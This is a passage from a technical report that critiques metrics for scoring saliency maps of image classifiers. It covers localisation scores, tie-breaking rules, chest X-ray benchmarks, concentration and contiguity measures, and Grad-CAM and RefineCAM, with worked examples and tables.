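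Klotz and colleagues also object that outlines of land cover are expensive to draw and can be outdated, and that labels depend on each other. For example, ships usually appear with sea, so a classifier may use the sea as evidence for "ship", which a localisation score would count as an error.

### One object out of several

Suppose an image contains n objects of equal size and a map marks one of them perfectly and nothing else. The pointing game counts a hit because the map's highest cell lies in an object, and the mass accuracy is 1 because all of the map's mass lies inside that object. The IoU is only 1/n, or 0.2 for five objects, because the union includes the objects that the map missed. The case is realistic because Grad-CAM, which averages gradients over the whole image, can localise just one of five aeroplanes in a scene.

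Rank accuracy falls in between. The marked object fills the first K/n places, and the remaining places go to other cells, some of which by chance belong to the missed objects.

The table shows this for two strips of five cells each on the 100-cell grid. The strips span the same five columns, with six empty rows between them. The merged block covers both strips and the rows between them, 40 cells in all. Each map has the value 1 on its highlighted cells and 0 elsewhere, and ties are broken at random.

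| Map | Pointing game | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both strips | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One strip | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Merged block | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Whole image | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

All four scores rank the map that misses a strip above the map that merges the two. This may be the wrong order for a reader who needs to know how many objects there are, or for a doctor who must not overlook one.

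When the objects are large, a map that highlights the whole image can have a higher IoU than one that marks a single object perfectly. For two bands of 30 cells, a map that marks one band perfectly has an IoU of 0.50, while a map that highlights the whole image has 0.60. The corrected score of the one-band map is −0.25. In general, a perfect map of one of n equal-sized objects has a lower IoU than a map of the whole image whenever the objects together cover more than 1/n of the image.

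### Ties for the highest value

The pointing game is designed for maps with a single highest cell, but many maps have ties. When KernelSHAP and LIME work on superpixels, they give every pixel in a superpixel the same value, so a whole superpixel shares the maximum. Quantus, a widely used software library for scoring explanations, counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies inside the object. A constant map therefore gets a hit on every image that contains an object.

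This rule also changes the chance level. On the 100-cell grid, suppose the tied maximum is a block of 2×2 cells at a random position. An object of two rows by five cells, away from the edges, covers 10% of the image, but the block touches it in 18 of 81 possible positions, or 22%. A band of six rows in the middle of the grid covers 60% of the image, and the block touches it in 78% of positions. In relative terms, the increase is largest for small objects, and subtracting a no longer removes all of the score due to chance.

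*Playing the Network Backward* measured the effect on 565 test images from 50 ImageNet classes, again with ViT-B/16. It compared the usual rule with the expected result of picking one tied pixel at random, and with a version that first averages each map over 16×16-pixel cells.

| Method | Median number of tied pixels | Any tied pixel counts | One tied pixel at random | Maps averaged over 16×16 cells |
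|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,031 | 0.961 | 0.833 | 0.903 |
| LIME | 1,104 | 0.897 | 0.693 | 0.786 |
| TIBAV (uses attention) | 256 | 0.878 | 0.784 | 0.878 |
| LRP-γ (LRP with extra weight on positive contributions) | 1 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.968 |
| AttnLRP (LRP for transformers) | 1 | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.926 |
| RG+Eq (the paper's own method) | 1 | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.919 |
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0.361 | 0.361 | 0.382 |

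KernelSHAP clearly leads under the usual rule. With one random pixel, its score drops by 0.128 and four other methods overtake it. Those four, including a version of LRP not shown in the table, also lead when all maps have the same resolution.

TIBAV scores 0.878 both before and after averaging. Its maps already consist of tied patches of 256 pixels, so the lenient tie rule evidently still applies within each cell of the averaged maps. Averaging makes the bonus from this rule the same for every method but doesn't remove it, so the absolute scores in the last column are still too high. Picking a random tied pixel keeps the chance level at a, which makes it the better choice when also correcting for object size.

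The paper's new methods score highest on mass accuracy but not on the pointing game, so its authors had some reason to examine the tie rule closely. But the check is simple arithmetic, and it also removes any tie bonus from the attention-based methods.

### Chest X-rays

The most detailed evidence on object size and number comes from medicine. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui et al., 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. One group of radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on test images from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. A separate group outlined the same findings, to show how well experts agree, and marked the single most representative point for each.

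The study used IoU and the pointing game's hit rate, which can give very different results. In one X-ray with fluid around the lung, the saliency map's outline had an IoU of only 0.078, but the map's highest point was a hit. In another, a radiologist's outline had an IoU of 0.682, but the chosen point was a miss.

Grad-CAM on DenseNet121, a convolutional network, generally did best of the saliency methods. According to a preprint of the study, it was 26.6% worse than the radiologists on IoU and 29.4% worse on hit rate, averaged over the ten findings. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2% and 65.9%. The network's accuracy didn't predict how well Grad-CAM did. The network recognised support devices, such as tubes and wires, very well (area under the ROC curve 0.969), but Grad-CAM's IoU for them was 0.163.

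To explain the gap, Saporta and colleagues ran regressions on four features of each finding: its size, its number of separate instances, and two measures of how far its shape departs from a compact rectangle. IoU and hit rate both rose with size (coefficient 0.566 for IoU) and fell with both shape measures.

Scores would rise with object size by chance alone, since even a map with a randomly placed peak hits large findings more often. The gap between the maps and radiologists is more informative because both have the same chance level, and this gap was larger for small findings. Chance can also shrink the gap on large objects, by a factor of 1 − a, where a is the fraction of the image the object covers, but chest findings rarely cover enough of the image for this to matter much. The sign of the coefficient is more reliable than its size, which is harder to interpret. According to the preprint,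 the features were scaled by their standard deviation, but the slope would then be at most the standard deviation of IoU, which can't exceed about 0.5 for a score between 0 and 1.

The evidence on the number of instances is weaker. The abstract of an early preprint lists three weaknesses of Grad-CAM relative to radiologists: findings with multiple instances, small findings and complex shapes. The abstract of the published article lists only the last two.

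The claim about instances needs care because, in the preprint's regressions, Grad-CAM's own hit rate hardly changed with the number of instances (coefficient −0.051, 95% interval −0.364 to 0.244), while its gap to the radiologists widened (0.470, 0.114 to 0.825). If both regressions used the same images, the gap must have widened mostly because the radiologists hit more often when there were more instances. A point on any instance counts as a hit, so more instances can make the pointing game easier for someone who recognises them. For IoU, the coefficient was −0.115, and its interval (−0.220 to −0.009) just excluded zero. The preprint nevertheless reports no significant effect, probably because its p-values were corrected for multiple testing.

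When a radiologist and the researchers looked at the maps together, they saw that Grad-CAM often highlighted multiple instances as one large merged area instead of highlighting each separately, like the merged block in the table above. The pointing game uses only the map's highest point, so it can't detect the merging unless that point falls between the instances.

### Detection rates by box size

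*CLARiTy* (Statheros, Wang and Klein, 2025) gives a more direct breakdown by size. The model is a transformer that classifies chest X-rays and draws boxes around findings. It learns from image-level labels and from masks of anatomical regions such as the heart and lungs, but not from boxes or outlines of the findings. The table shows the share of 493 annotated boxes, from a public US National Institutes of Health collection, that overlapped some predicted box with an IoU of at least 0.5. The two versions of the model take images 224 and 512 pixels across.

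| Area of the annotated box | Found by the 512-pixel version | Found by the 224-pixel version | Boxes of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5% of the image | 16.7% | 5.6% | 36 |
| From 0.5% to 1% | 10.5% | 5.3% | 38 |
| From 1% to 2% | 17.3% | 17.3% | 75 |
| From 2% to 5% | 11.1% | 15.7% | 108 |
| From 5% to 10% | 19.5% | 28.7% | 87 |
| 10% or more | 64.4% | 63.8% | 149 |

Resolution explains part of this trend. The 224-pixel model divides the image into 14×14 patches, each about 0.5% of the image, so a typical nodule fills a single patch. The 512-pixel model has patches about a fifth of that size and finds more of the smallest boxes. Chance can't explain the trend, because a box around the whole image reaches an IoU of 0.5 only if the finding covers at least half of the image.

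The jump in detection rate at 10% of image area also reflects the type of finding. Both versions of the model found every enlarged heart at every IoU threshold that Statheros and colleagues tested, and the typical box for that finding covers 17.4% of the image. The heart is always in roughly the same place, and the model had learned its outline from the anatomical masks. For boxes under 10% of the image, the larger model's detection rate never exceeds 20% and does not rise steadily with area.

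The same study shows that predicting more regions can raise a score. Its measure gives credit if any predicted box matches and does not penalize surplus ones. An older rule thresholds each heatmap at two fixed levels and draws a box around every isolated region. It produced 2.4 to 3.5 times as many boxes as CLARiTy's own rule from the same heatmaps, and with that many boxes it beat all the published results in the comparison at every threshold. When both rules were limited to one box per annotated instance, the older rule found 14.4% of the boxes at an IoU of 0.5 and CLARiTy's rule found 26.1%, using the smaller model and averaging over findings. A method that splits its map into many regions has more chances to match, so detection rates need either a limit on the number of boxes or an accompanying count of surplus boxes.

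### Scoring coverage, precision and each object separately

Reporting coverage and precision separately avoids some of these problems. Coverage is the fraction of the object that the map highlights, and precision is the fraction of the highlighted cells that fall on the object. Boggust and colleagues call these ground truth coverage and saliency coverage. In the two-strip example, the map of one strip has a coverage of 0.5 and a precision of 1, while the merged block has a coverage of 1 and a precision of 0.25. IoU gives each map a single score, which doesn't show that the first map misses half the object and the second highlights cells outside it.

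*Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) proposes a pair of this kind, annotation coverage and saliency precision, for chest X-rays whose annotation boxes are often much larger than the disease inside them. Faruqui and Dubey trained 224 classifiers, most with an added penalty that steers Grad-CAM maps towards the boxes. The strength of the penalty controlled a trade-off between the two measures, which a single overlap score would have hidden.

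Precision and coverage both still depend on area. A random map's precision is the object's area a, and its coverage is the highlighted area h. Faruqui and Dubey keep the top 50% of each heatmap. If this means half of the cells, a random map has a coverage of 0.5, and even a perfect map has a precision of at most 0.2 for an object covering 10% of the image. The earlier correction for object size can be applied to precision, and the same correction with h in place of a is needed for coverage.

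Faruqui and Dubey merge all boxes for an image into one mask, a common practice that discards the number of objects. Suppose an image has one object of 36 cells and another of 4. A map that covers all of the larger object and none of the smaller has a coverage of 0.9 on the merged mask, so missing the small object lowers the score by only 0.1. If coverage is computed for each object and then averaged, the same map scores 0.5.

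Standard scores for salient object detection also favour large objects. Models for this task learn to outline the objects that stand out in a photograph, and human outlines are the correct answer by definition. Size-invariant versions of the scores divide the image into parts, score the part around each object separately and average the results. Evaluations of saliency maps for classifiers can use the same averaging, but they cannot assume that a map should mark every object, since a classifier may need only one of them.

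Averaging coverage over objects can also hide differences between maps. With two equal objects, a map that covers one completely and misses the other averages 0.5, as does a map that covers half of each. Counting the objects that reach a stated level of coverage distinguishes the two maps. Precision is best reported as one figure for the whole map, because a highlighted cell outside every object can't be assigned to any one of them.

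Per-object scores also need annotations that mark each object separately. This is straightforward for aeroplanes and nodules, but harder for a forest that a road cuts in two, where the number of objects depends on how the annotator treated the road.

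## Measures of concentration and of fragmentation

Concentration measures need only the map itself, and so do measures of fragmentation, which describe whether the highlighted cells lie together or apart.

Papers often call concentration "complexity" or "sparsity". In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed formulas for properties of explanations and found that papers use the same name for different quantities and different names for the same quantity. They describe complexity as the mental effort an explanation demands, but note that the formulas for it essentially measure the explanation's size. A smaller explanation isn't always better. A loan applicant may want a short list of things to change, while a scientist studying protein interactions may accept a longer explanation with some false leads rather than miss a real interaction.

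### Four measures of concentration

Let v₁ to vₙ be the absolute values of a map's n cells, T their total, and pᵢ = vᵢ/T the share of the total in cell i. The Gini index, which many papers call sparseness, weights each value by its rank:

G = Σᵢ (2i − n − 1) vᵢ / (n × T), with the values in rising order

It is 0 for a constant map and close to 1 when one cell holds everything. (Klotz and colleagues print a version that also divides by n − 1. That version could never exceed 1/n, and they report scores up to 0.71, so the extra factor is presumably a misprint.) The entropy of the normalised values is

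H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and it runs the other way, from 0 for a single cell to ln n for a constant map. The maximum-to-mean ratio divides the highest value by the average one. The half-mass share is the smallest share of cells that together hold half of T.

Suppose a map has the same value on m of the 100 cells and 0 on the rest.

| Measure | m = 10 | m = 60 | General formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index (higher = more concentrated) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1 − m/n |
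| Entropy (lower = more concentrated) | 2.30 | 4.09 | ln m |
| Maximum-to-mean ratio (higher = more concentrated) | 10 | 1.67 | n/m |
| Half-mass share (lower = more concentrated) | 0.05 | 0.30 | m/(2n) |

For such a map, all four measures depend only on the highlighted area. When the values vary, the measures no longer correspond to the same area. The invented map from the start of the report has four cells of value 10, six of 6, three of 4 and 87 of 1. The next table gives its score on each measure and the number of equal cells that would produce that score.

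| Measure | Map as it stands | Equal cells | After subtracting the lowest value | Equal cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.38 | 62 | 0.90 | 10 |
| Entropy | 4.17 | 65 | 2.49 | 12 |
| Maximum-to-mean ratio | 5.7 | 18 | 12.0 | 8 |
| Half-mass share | 0.13 | 26 | 0.05 | 10 |

The faint background holds half of the total, so the Gini index and the entropy correspond to an effective area of about 60 cells. With the background removed, all four measures give 8 to 12 cells. The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison. Compared with a map of 20 equal cells, the unadjusted map is more concentrated by the ratio (5.7 against 5) but less concentrated by the other three measures.

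The ratio depends heavily on one cell. If one of ten equal cells doubles in value, the ratio rises from 10 to 18.2, while the Gini index rises from 0.90 to 0.91, the entropy falls from 2.30 to 2.27, and the half-mass share stays at 0.05.

Gomez and colleagues proposed the ratio of a map's maximum to its mean, which they called Sparsity, to complement deletion and insertion, which ignore a map's values. They rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, so Sparsity equals 1 divided by the map's mean, the reciprocal of the complexity term in ADCC. They argued that a high value means a precise focus, which people may find easier to understand, but left testing this to a future user study. They measured Sparsity on photographs of birds, for saliency methods applied to ResNet-50 and for networks that produce their own attention maps.

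| Method or network | Maximum-to-mean ratio | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation CAM | 8.54 | 0.022 | 0.26 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 6.73 | 0.016 | 0.21 |
| RISE | 6.63 | 0.028 | 0.18 |
| Score-CAM | 5.96 | 0.021 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.28 | 0.029 | 0.16 |
| AM (probably the plain activation map) | 4.04 | 0.036 | 0.22 |
| BR-NPA (own attention maps) | 16.02 | 0.016 | 0.49 |
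| ProtoTree (own attention maps) | 13.75 | 0.212 | 0.43 |
| B-CNN (own attention maps) | 12.74 | 0.021 | 0.30 |
| IBP (own attention maps) | 6.56 | 0.081 | 0.48 |
| ProtoPNet (own attention maps) | 2.18 | 0.296 | 0.37 |

More concentrated maps don't reliably get better removal scores. BR-NPA has the most concentrated maps and the best scores on both tests, but ProtoTree's maps are nearly as concentrated and its deletion score is the second worst. Networks that produce their own maps also have an advantage on the ratio, because each produces several maps per image and Gomez and colleagues scored only the most important one. The ratio therefore doesn't reflect how far the evidence is spread across a network's maps.

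Grad-CAM++ maps are more concentrated than Grad-CAM maps here, with means of roughly 15% and 19% of the maximum, respectively. Poppi and colleagues found the opposite on all six of their networks, while the Bangla sign-language study found the same order as here. A method's concentration evidently depends on the network and the images, so a ranking from one study may not hold in another.

### Moving the cells around

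The maximum-to-mean ratio and the other three measures don't depend on where the cells lie, because their formulas use only the values, in sorted order or as a sum. Ten highlighted cells get the four scores in the m = 10 column above whether they form one block or are scattered so that none touch. The scores also stay the same if the shuffle moves every highlighted cell off the evidence. Concentration scores therefore don't reflect the number of regions or whether the map is right.

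This may help explain a result from satellite images. Klotz and colleagues tested metrics with MetaQuantus, which disturbs the image or the network slightly, and then strongly enough to change the prediction. A reliable metric's value should change little in the first case and clearly in the second. On a scale from 0 to 1, MetaQuantus rated entropy 0.63 and the Gini index 0.57, against 0.79 for the best metric, which measures how stable an explanation is. Both concentration measures were rated lower mainly because their values changed too little under the strong disturbances. This would happen if the disturbed map had similar values in different places, although Klotz and colleagues attribute it to land-cover classes that fill large parts of the image.

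### Concentration when the evidence is large

Both maps in the first table could be perfect. If the evidence covers 60 cells, a correct map has a Gini index of 0.40, while a map that marks only ten of those cells has an index of 0.90.

Klotz and colleagues compare two saliency maps for an aerial image labelled "forest" in which trees cover nearly everything. An occlusion map marks the forest evenly and has a Gini index of 0.08, while an LRP map concentrates on one small area and has 0.47. They regard the occlusion map as easy to read and the LRP map as compact but misleading, so in their view the index ranks the wrong map higher. Their general objection is sound, because scoring maps by concentration assumes that a few distinctive pixels decide the class, which is often false for land cover. The example is weaker evidence that the occlusion map is the better of these two. The outline of the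 forest shows where the trees are, which isn't necessarily what the classifier used, and Klotz and colleagues themselves say that a small part of a large class may carry the information that decides the label. Their occlusion window was also 50 pixels wide on images 120 pixels wide, so it covered 17% of the image at a time, and maps made that way can't be very concentrated, whatever the network does.

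The two measures also rank methods differently. On a set of Sentinel-2 satellite images, the occlusion maps had the lowest Gini index of the five methods (0.35, against 0.60 for DeepLIFT). The same maps had the highest entropy score (0.52, against 0.30 for DeepLIFT), which Klotz and colleagues report so that higher is better.

Effective complexity avoids some of this by also running the model. It ranks the cells by attribution, keeps the top k as they are, redraws the others at random, and takes the smallest k for which the output stays within a chosen tolerance ε of the original:

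EC = the smallest k for which the average of |f(x) − f(xₖ)| is at most ε

Here xₖ is the image with only its top k cells kept, and the average is over the random draws. Some versions replace the absolute difference with a different loss. In effect, the measure finds the point on an insertion curve where the output has nearly recovered.

In the model whose output equals the share of the evidence still visible, with ε = 0.1 and redrawn cells that contribute nothing, a perfect map has an effective complexity of 9 at a = 0.1 and 54 at a = 0.6. The map that marks ten of the 60 evidence cells and ranks the rest at random needs about 89 cells, the same as a wholly random order. Its Gini index of 0.90 did not reveal that it missed the other 50 evidence cells. A perfect map's effective complexity rises with the evidence area, so a high value isn't a fault in itself. It measures only how far down a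 given ranking one has to go, and it can safely be used to compare two maps of the same image but not averages over different images.

Effective complexity also barely reflects redundant regions. If either of two five-cell strips is enough for the prediction, a map that ranks one strip first has an effective complexity of 5, whether it ranks the other next or last. The result also depends on how the hidden cells are redrawn, as in any removal test.

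The same caution applies to comparisons between networks. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, found that class activation maps tended to be less complex and more faithful for networks trained to place images of the same class close together in their internal representation than for networks trained in the usual way. The same method produced both sets of maps, so the contrastively trained networks may simply rely on a smaller part of the image. In that case, the lower complexity would be no reason to call their maps better.

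### Measures that depend on arrangement

The simplest measure of arrangement is the number of regions. The largest region's share of all highlighted cells shows whether one region dominates. Contiguity is the share of highlighted cells that have at least one highlighted neighbour.

The arrangements in the next table all have ten salient cells of equal value, so they have the same entropy, Gini index, maximum-to-mean ratio and half-mass share. Cells count as neighbours if they share an edge.

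| Arrangement of ten cells | Regions | Largest region's share | Contiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A block of nine and one cell apart | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Two strips of five | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Five separate pairs | 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Ten scattered cells | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |

Contiguity separates scattered cells from clusters, but it gives five separate pairs the same perfect score as one block. The number of regions increases by one whether the addition is a single stray cell or a second strip, while the largest region's share distinguishes the two. None of the three measures can determine which arrangement is correct, because that depends on the evidence.

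*SSplain* measures the size of the largest region during the insertion test. At each step, it builds a graph from the pixels restored so far, counts the pixels in the largest connected component, and divides by the same count for the whole image. The whole image is a suitable reference because the blood vessels in a retinal photograph form a connected network. In the paper's plots, the ratio for its own method stays above those of nine other methods on 100 test images.

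Part of this advantage comes from the set-up. The method can mark only vessel pixels, while most of its competitors also rank black background pixels highly, and restoring a black pixel adds nothing to any vessel. At a given step, a competitor may therefore have a smaller component because some of its pixels are in the background, even if its pixels are well connected.

The printed rule for the graph is also unusual, because it joins two adjacent pixels when their values differ. It therefore links a vessel pixel to a black neighbour but not to an equally bright one. Two restored pixels separated by one black pixel then belong to the same component. If the code follows the printed formula, the measure connects regions across small gaps and understates fragmentation.

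### Threshold, resolution and smoothing

Lowering the threshold on the invented map increases the number of highlighted cells from 4 to 10 and then to 13. A second region appears at 10 cells and has merged with the first at 13, so the largest region's share falls from 1.0 to 0.6 and then returns to 1.0. Contiguity stays at 1.0 because every highlighted cell has a highlighted neighbour at all three thresholds.

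A fixed threshold can give misleading results when maps have different overall levels. LRP distributes a fixed total over the image, so a large class gets less per pixel. In an image with farmland and buildings, Klotz and colleagues found values up to 0.02 for the farmland and up to 0.18 for the smaller built-up area. A threshold of 0.05 on both maps would highlight part of the buildings and no farmland. The four concentration measures avoid this problem because they divide by the map's total or mean.

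Area affects contiguity even for random maps. If 10 of the 100 cells are highlighted at random, a highlighted cell has a highlighted neighbour 29% of the time. With 60 random cells, the figure is 96%. Contiguity scores are therefore comparable only between maps with the same highlighted area, and the baseline needs to be a random map with that area.

Resolution affects some of these measures but not others. Suppose software enlarges the 10×10 map to 100×100 pixels by copying each cell into a block. Ten scattered cells remain ten regions with a largest share of 0.1, but contiguity rises from 0 to 1.0, because every pixel now has a neighbour from its own cell. The Gini index, the ratio and the half-mass share don't change. Entropy (H) rises from 2.30 to 6.91, and it still rises, from 0.50 to 0.75, when divided by its maximum, ln n. The difference ln n − H is 2.30 at both sizes.

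Smoothing makes a saliency map less concentrated but more contiguous. For example, suppose a map's only salient cells are four equal ones, far apart and away from the edges. Replacing each cell of the map with the average of itself and its eight neighbours turns each salient cell into a 3×3 patch.

| Measure | Four cells | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Entropy | 1.39 | 3.58 |
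| Maximum-to-mean ratio | 25 | 2.8 |
| Half-mass share | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Regions | 4 | 4 |
| Largest region's share | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Contiguity | 0 | 1.0 |

If two of the cells had been in the same row with one or two cells between them, their patches would have merged and the count would have fallen to three. Smoothing can therefore hide fragments without improving the map. A method can also build smoothness into its search, as *SSplain* does by penalising differences between neighbouring mask values. In its ablation, the connected component was larger when this penalty was combined with the limit on area. Tightening the limit below half of the vessel pixels made the largest component smaller and worsened the deletion and insertion results.

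### Concentration and contiguity in video maps

The most complete published figures on both properties come from video. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) propose a saliency method for VideoMamba, a classifier that reads a clip as one long sequence of patches. They measured the half-mass share over all patches in all frames, and contiguity among the top sixteenth of those patches. One control ranks patches at random, and another is a fixed patch at the centre of the frame, which does not depend on the clip, the network or the class.

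| Method | Half-mass share: Something-Something | Half-mass share: Kinetics | Half-mass share: COIN | Contiguity: Something-Something | Contiguity: Kinetics | Contiguity: COIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed centre | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.364 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.108 | 0.122 | 0.113 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
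| MambaLRP | 0.066 | 0.086 | 0.071 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| READ | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

Of the four methods, READ produces the most concentrated and most contiguous maps on every dataset, with half of their total saliency in 2% to 3% of the patches. But the fixed centre is more contiguous than all four, and Trędowicz and colleagues state that these measures don't establish faithfulness.

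The random control's half-mass share of 0.293 matches the theoretical value for uniform random values (1 − 1/√2). Its contiguity of 0.21 matches the chance level for a 14×14 grid if neighbours are patches that share an edge within one frame. If the study counted neighbours this way, a method can raise its contiguity just by choosing fewer frames. The same number of random patches confined to four of 16 frames would have a contiguity of about 0.65. READ gathers its top patches in fewer frames than MambaLRP, a version of LRP for this kind of network, so some of its lead in contiguity may come from using fewer frames and not from connected shapes within a frame.

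MambaLRP's broader maps scored better than READ's when the test ranked patches within each frame. The gap between insertion and deletion scores was 0.451 for MambaLRP and 0.364 for READ on Something-Something, 0.536 and 0.433 on Kinetics, and 0.564 and 0.467 on COIN. When the test ranked whole frames, READ scored better on two of the three datasets.

Some of READ's concentration also comes from a processing step. The method adds up contributions from the network's layers, and where the layers disagree about a patch, it shrinks the patch's score by multiplying it by the square of a measure of their agreement. Trędowicz and colleagues attribute the sparse maps to this step and to dropping all but the strongest channels. When they weakened the shrinking by not squaring the measure, the gap between insertion and deletion improved on both datasets they tried, for frames, patches and the two together,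 when the test filled hidden patches with the clip's average colour. When the test instead deleted the patches from the sequence, the weaker version still ranked frames better but ranked patches worse, most clearly on Kinetics.

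## Whether saliency methods highlight too much or break the evidence up

A saliency map highlights too much if it marks parts of the image that the model doesn't use. It breaks the evidence up if it shows separate pieces where the model uses one connected region. Both faults depend on what the model uses, so a broad or scattered map can be correct. For example, a map that covers 60% of an image is correct if the model uses that 60%.

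The evidence a network uses can also be very small. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), networks learned to classify CIFAR-10 photographs from only 5% of the pixels, about 51 per image, and reached 92% to 95% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way. A different network had chosen which pixels to keep, and the pixels did not have to be connected. The result may overstate how much information the pixel values contain, because the positions of the kept pixels could also reveal the class, as the outlines of removed areas did for Rong and colleagues.

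Surplus highlighting is easiest to prove when part of the image can't affect the output. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a network similar to VGG that could not use the lower part of the image. Most class activation methods still gave positive scores to that part. This shows surplus highlighting without assuming which objects matter, but it doesn't show how much of an ordinary Grad-CAM map is surplus.

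### Class activation maps and the coarse grid

Class activation maps are broad partly because they start from a coarse grid, with each cell covering about 2% of the image in a 7×7 grid and 0.5% in a 14×14 grid. Enlarging the grid to image size by bilinear interpolation then blends each cell's value into its neighbours. If one inner cell of a 7×7 grid has the value 1 and the rest have 0, the enlarged map is above zero over 8.2% of the image, four times the cell's area, and above half its maximum over about 1.3%.

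*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) attributes the square blocks in the maps of three transformer classifiers, Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S, to this enlargement. All three networks end in a 7×7 grid, and the edges of the blocks line up with its cells. Swin processes an image in shifting windows, but the blocks don't seem to depend on them, because the other two networks have no such windows and their blocks are as strong or stronger.

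Enlarging the map can also join regions. If two objects activate neighbouring cells, the map shows one region, but if there is an empty cell between them, it shows two. On an image 224 pixels wide, objects 32 pixels apart fall in neighbouring cells. This could explain some of the merging that radiologists saw in Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays.

If a map is brightest between two objects, the layer itself must have a high value there, because interpolated values never exceed the highest value at the surrounding cell centres. One possible reason is that each cell in a deep layer responds to a large part of the image, which may include both objects.

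### Two objects and one weight

Klotz and colleagues blame Grad-CAM's trouble with several objects on the averaging of gradients. Suppose one channel is active in two separate regions of N cells each, in a grid of Z cells. The gradient of the class score is ∇₁ in the first region, ∇₂ in the second and zero elsewhere. The channel's weight is then

ω = (N/Z) × (∇₁ + ∇₂)

They argue that the larger gradient dominates this sum, and that the map loses the detail needed to separate the objects.

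The formula is correct but doesn't explain why an object would vanish, because Grad-CAM multiplies the channel's activation in both regions by the same ω. The table assumes an activation of 1 in each region and compares Grad-CAM with a method such as LayerCAM, which weights each position by its own gradient. The Grad-CAM columns omit the factor N/Z, which rescaling removes.

| Gradients in regions 1 and 2 | Grad-CAM, region 1 | Grad-CAM, region 2 | Separate weights, region 1 | Separate weights, region 2 |
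|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel: 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| One channel: 1 and 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| One channel: 1 and −1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A channel for each region: 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A channel for each region: 0.9 and −0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

When the regions share a channel, averaging makes them look equally important, even if the score is nine times as sensitive to the first. Without a threshold, one region disappears while the other stays only if it activates different channels and those channels get a low or negative weight. That could happen if the second object is partly hidden or seen from another angle. A threshold can also remove a region just because its activation is weaker.

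Averaging the gradients loses nothing at the last convolutional layer of networks such as ResNet-50. These networks average each channel over the grid before the final linear step, so every position in a channel has the same gradient and ∇₁ always equals ∇₂. If Grad-CAM misses an aeroplane in such a network, averaging the gradients isn't the reason.

The second row of the table suggests how a map can highlight a region the model can't use. The gradient is zero in that region, but the channel's weight comes from the other region and still multiplies any activation in the unused one. This probably explains part of what Taimeskhanov and colleagues found, if their network still computes activations for the lower part of the image.

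### RefineCAM

Earlier layers have finer grids, for example 56×56, but class activation maps made from them are noisy and less specific to the class. RefineCAM, which Domeniconi and colleagues propose alongside ARCC, computes a map at a chosen layer and at every deeper one. It enlarges the maps to image size and multiplies them pixel by pixel, so a pixel stays bright only if it is bright in every map. It then rescales the result.

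The table gives each method's mean ARCC score on 1,000 ImageNet photographs at the shallowest layer, with and without RefineCAM. Higher scores are better.

| Method | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.15 → 0.07 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
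| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.42 → 0.48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.36 |

RefineCAM raised the score in 13 of the 20 comparisons. It lowered the score for Guided Grad-CAM on every network and for three of the other four methods on Swin-Tiny, the only transformer tested. On VGG-11, DeepLIFT scored 0.54 without refinement and beat all the refined maps.

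The starting scores come from the shallowest layer, where these methods do poorly, but most users apply them to the last layer. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether RefineCAM improves on the usual coarse map from the last layer.

ARCC also gives higher scores to maps with a low mean value, and multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 lowers the mean. This effect appears in a test of other ways to combine the layers, where the product scored 0.63 for Grad-CAM++ on 100 images and the geometric mean scored 0.57. The geometric mean is a root of the product, so it ranks the pixels in the same order and gets the same ROAD score. The product's lead can come only from the two other parts of ARCC, complexity and coherency. Domeniconi and colleagues suggest that multiplication filters noise better, but these scores don't show that it locates the evidence better.

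Multiplying maps across layers can also remove real evidence. Suppose one region has the value 1 at each of four layers and a second region has 0.7. The second region's product is 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24, which falls below the midpoint threshold even though every layer marked the region clearly. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that RefineCAM can't recover a region that the original maps omit.

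### Grainy gradients and XRAI

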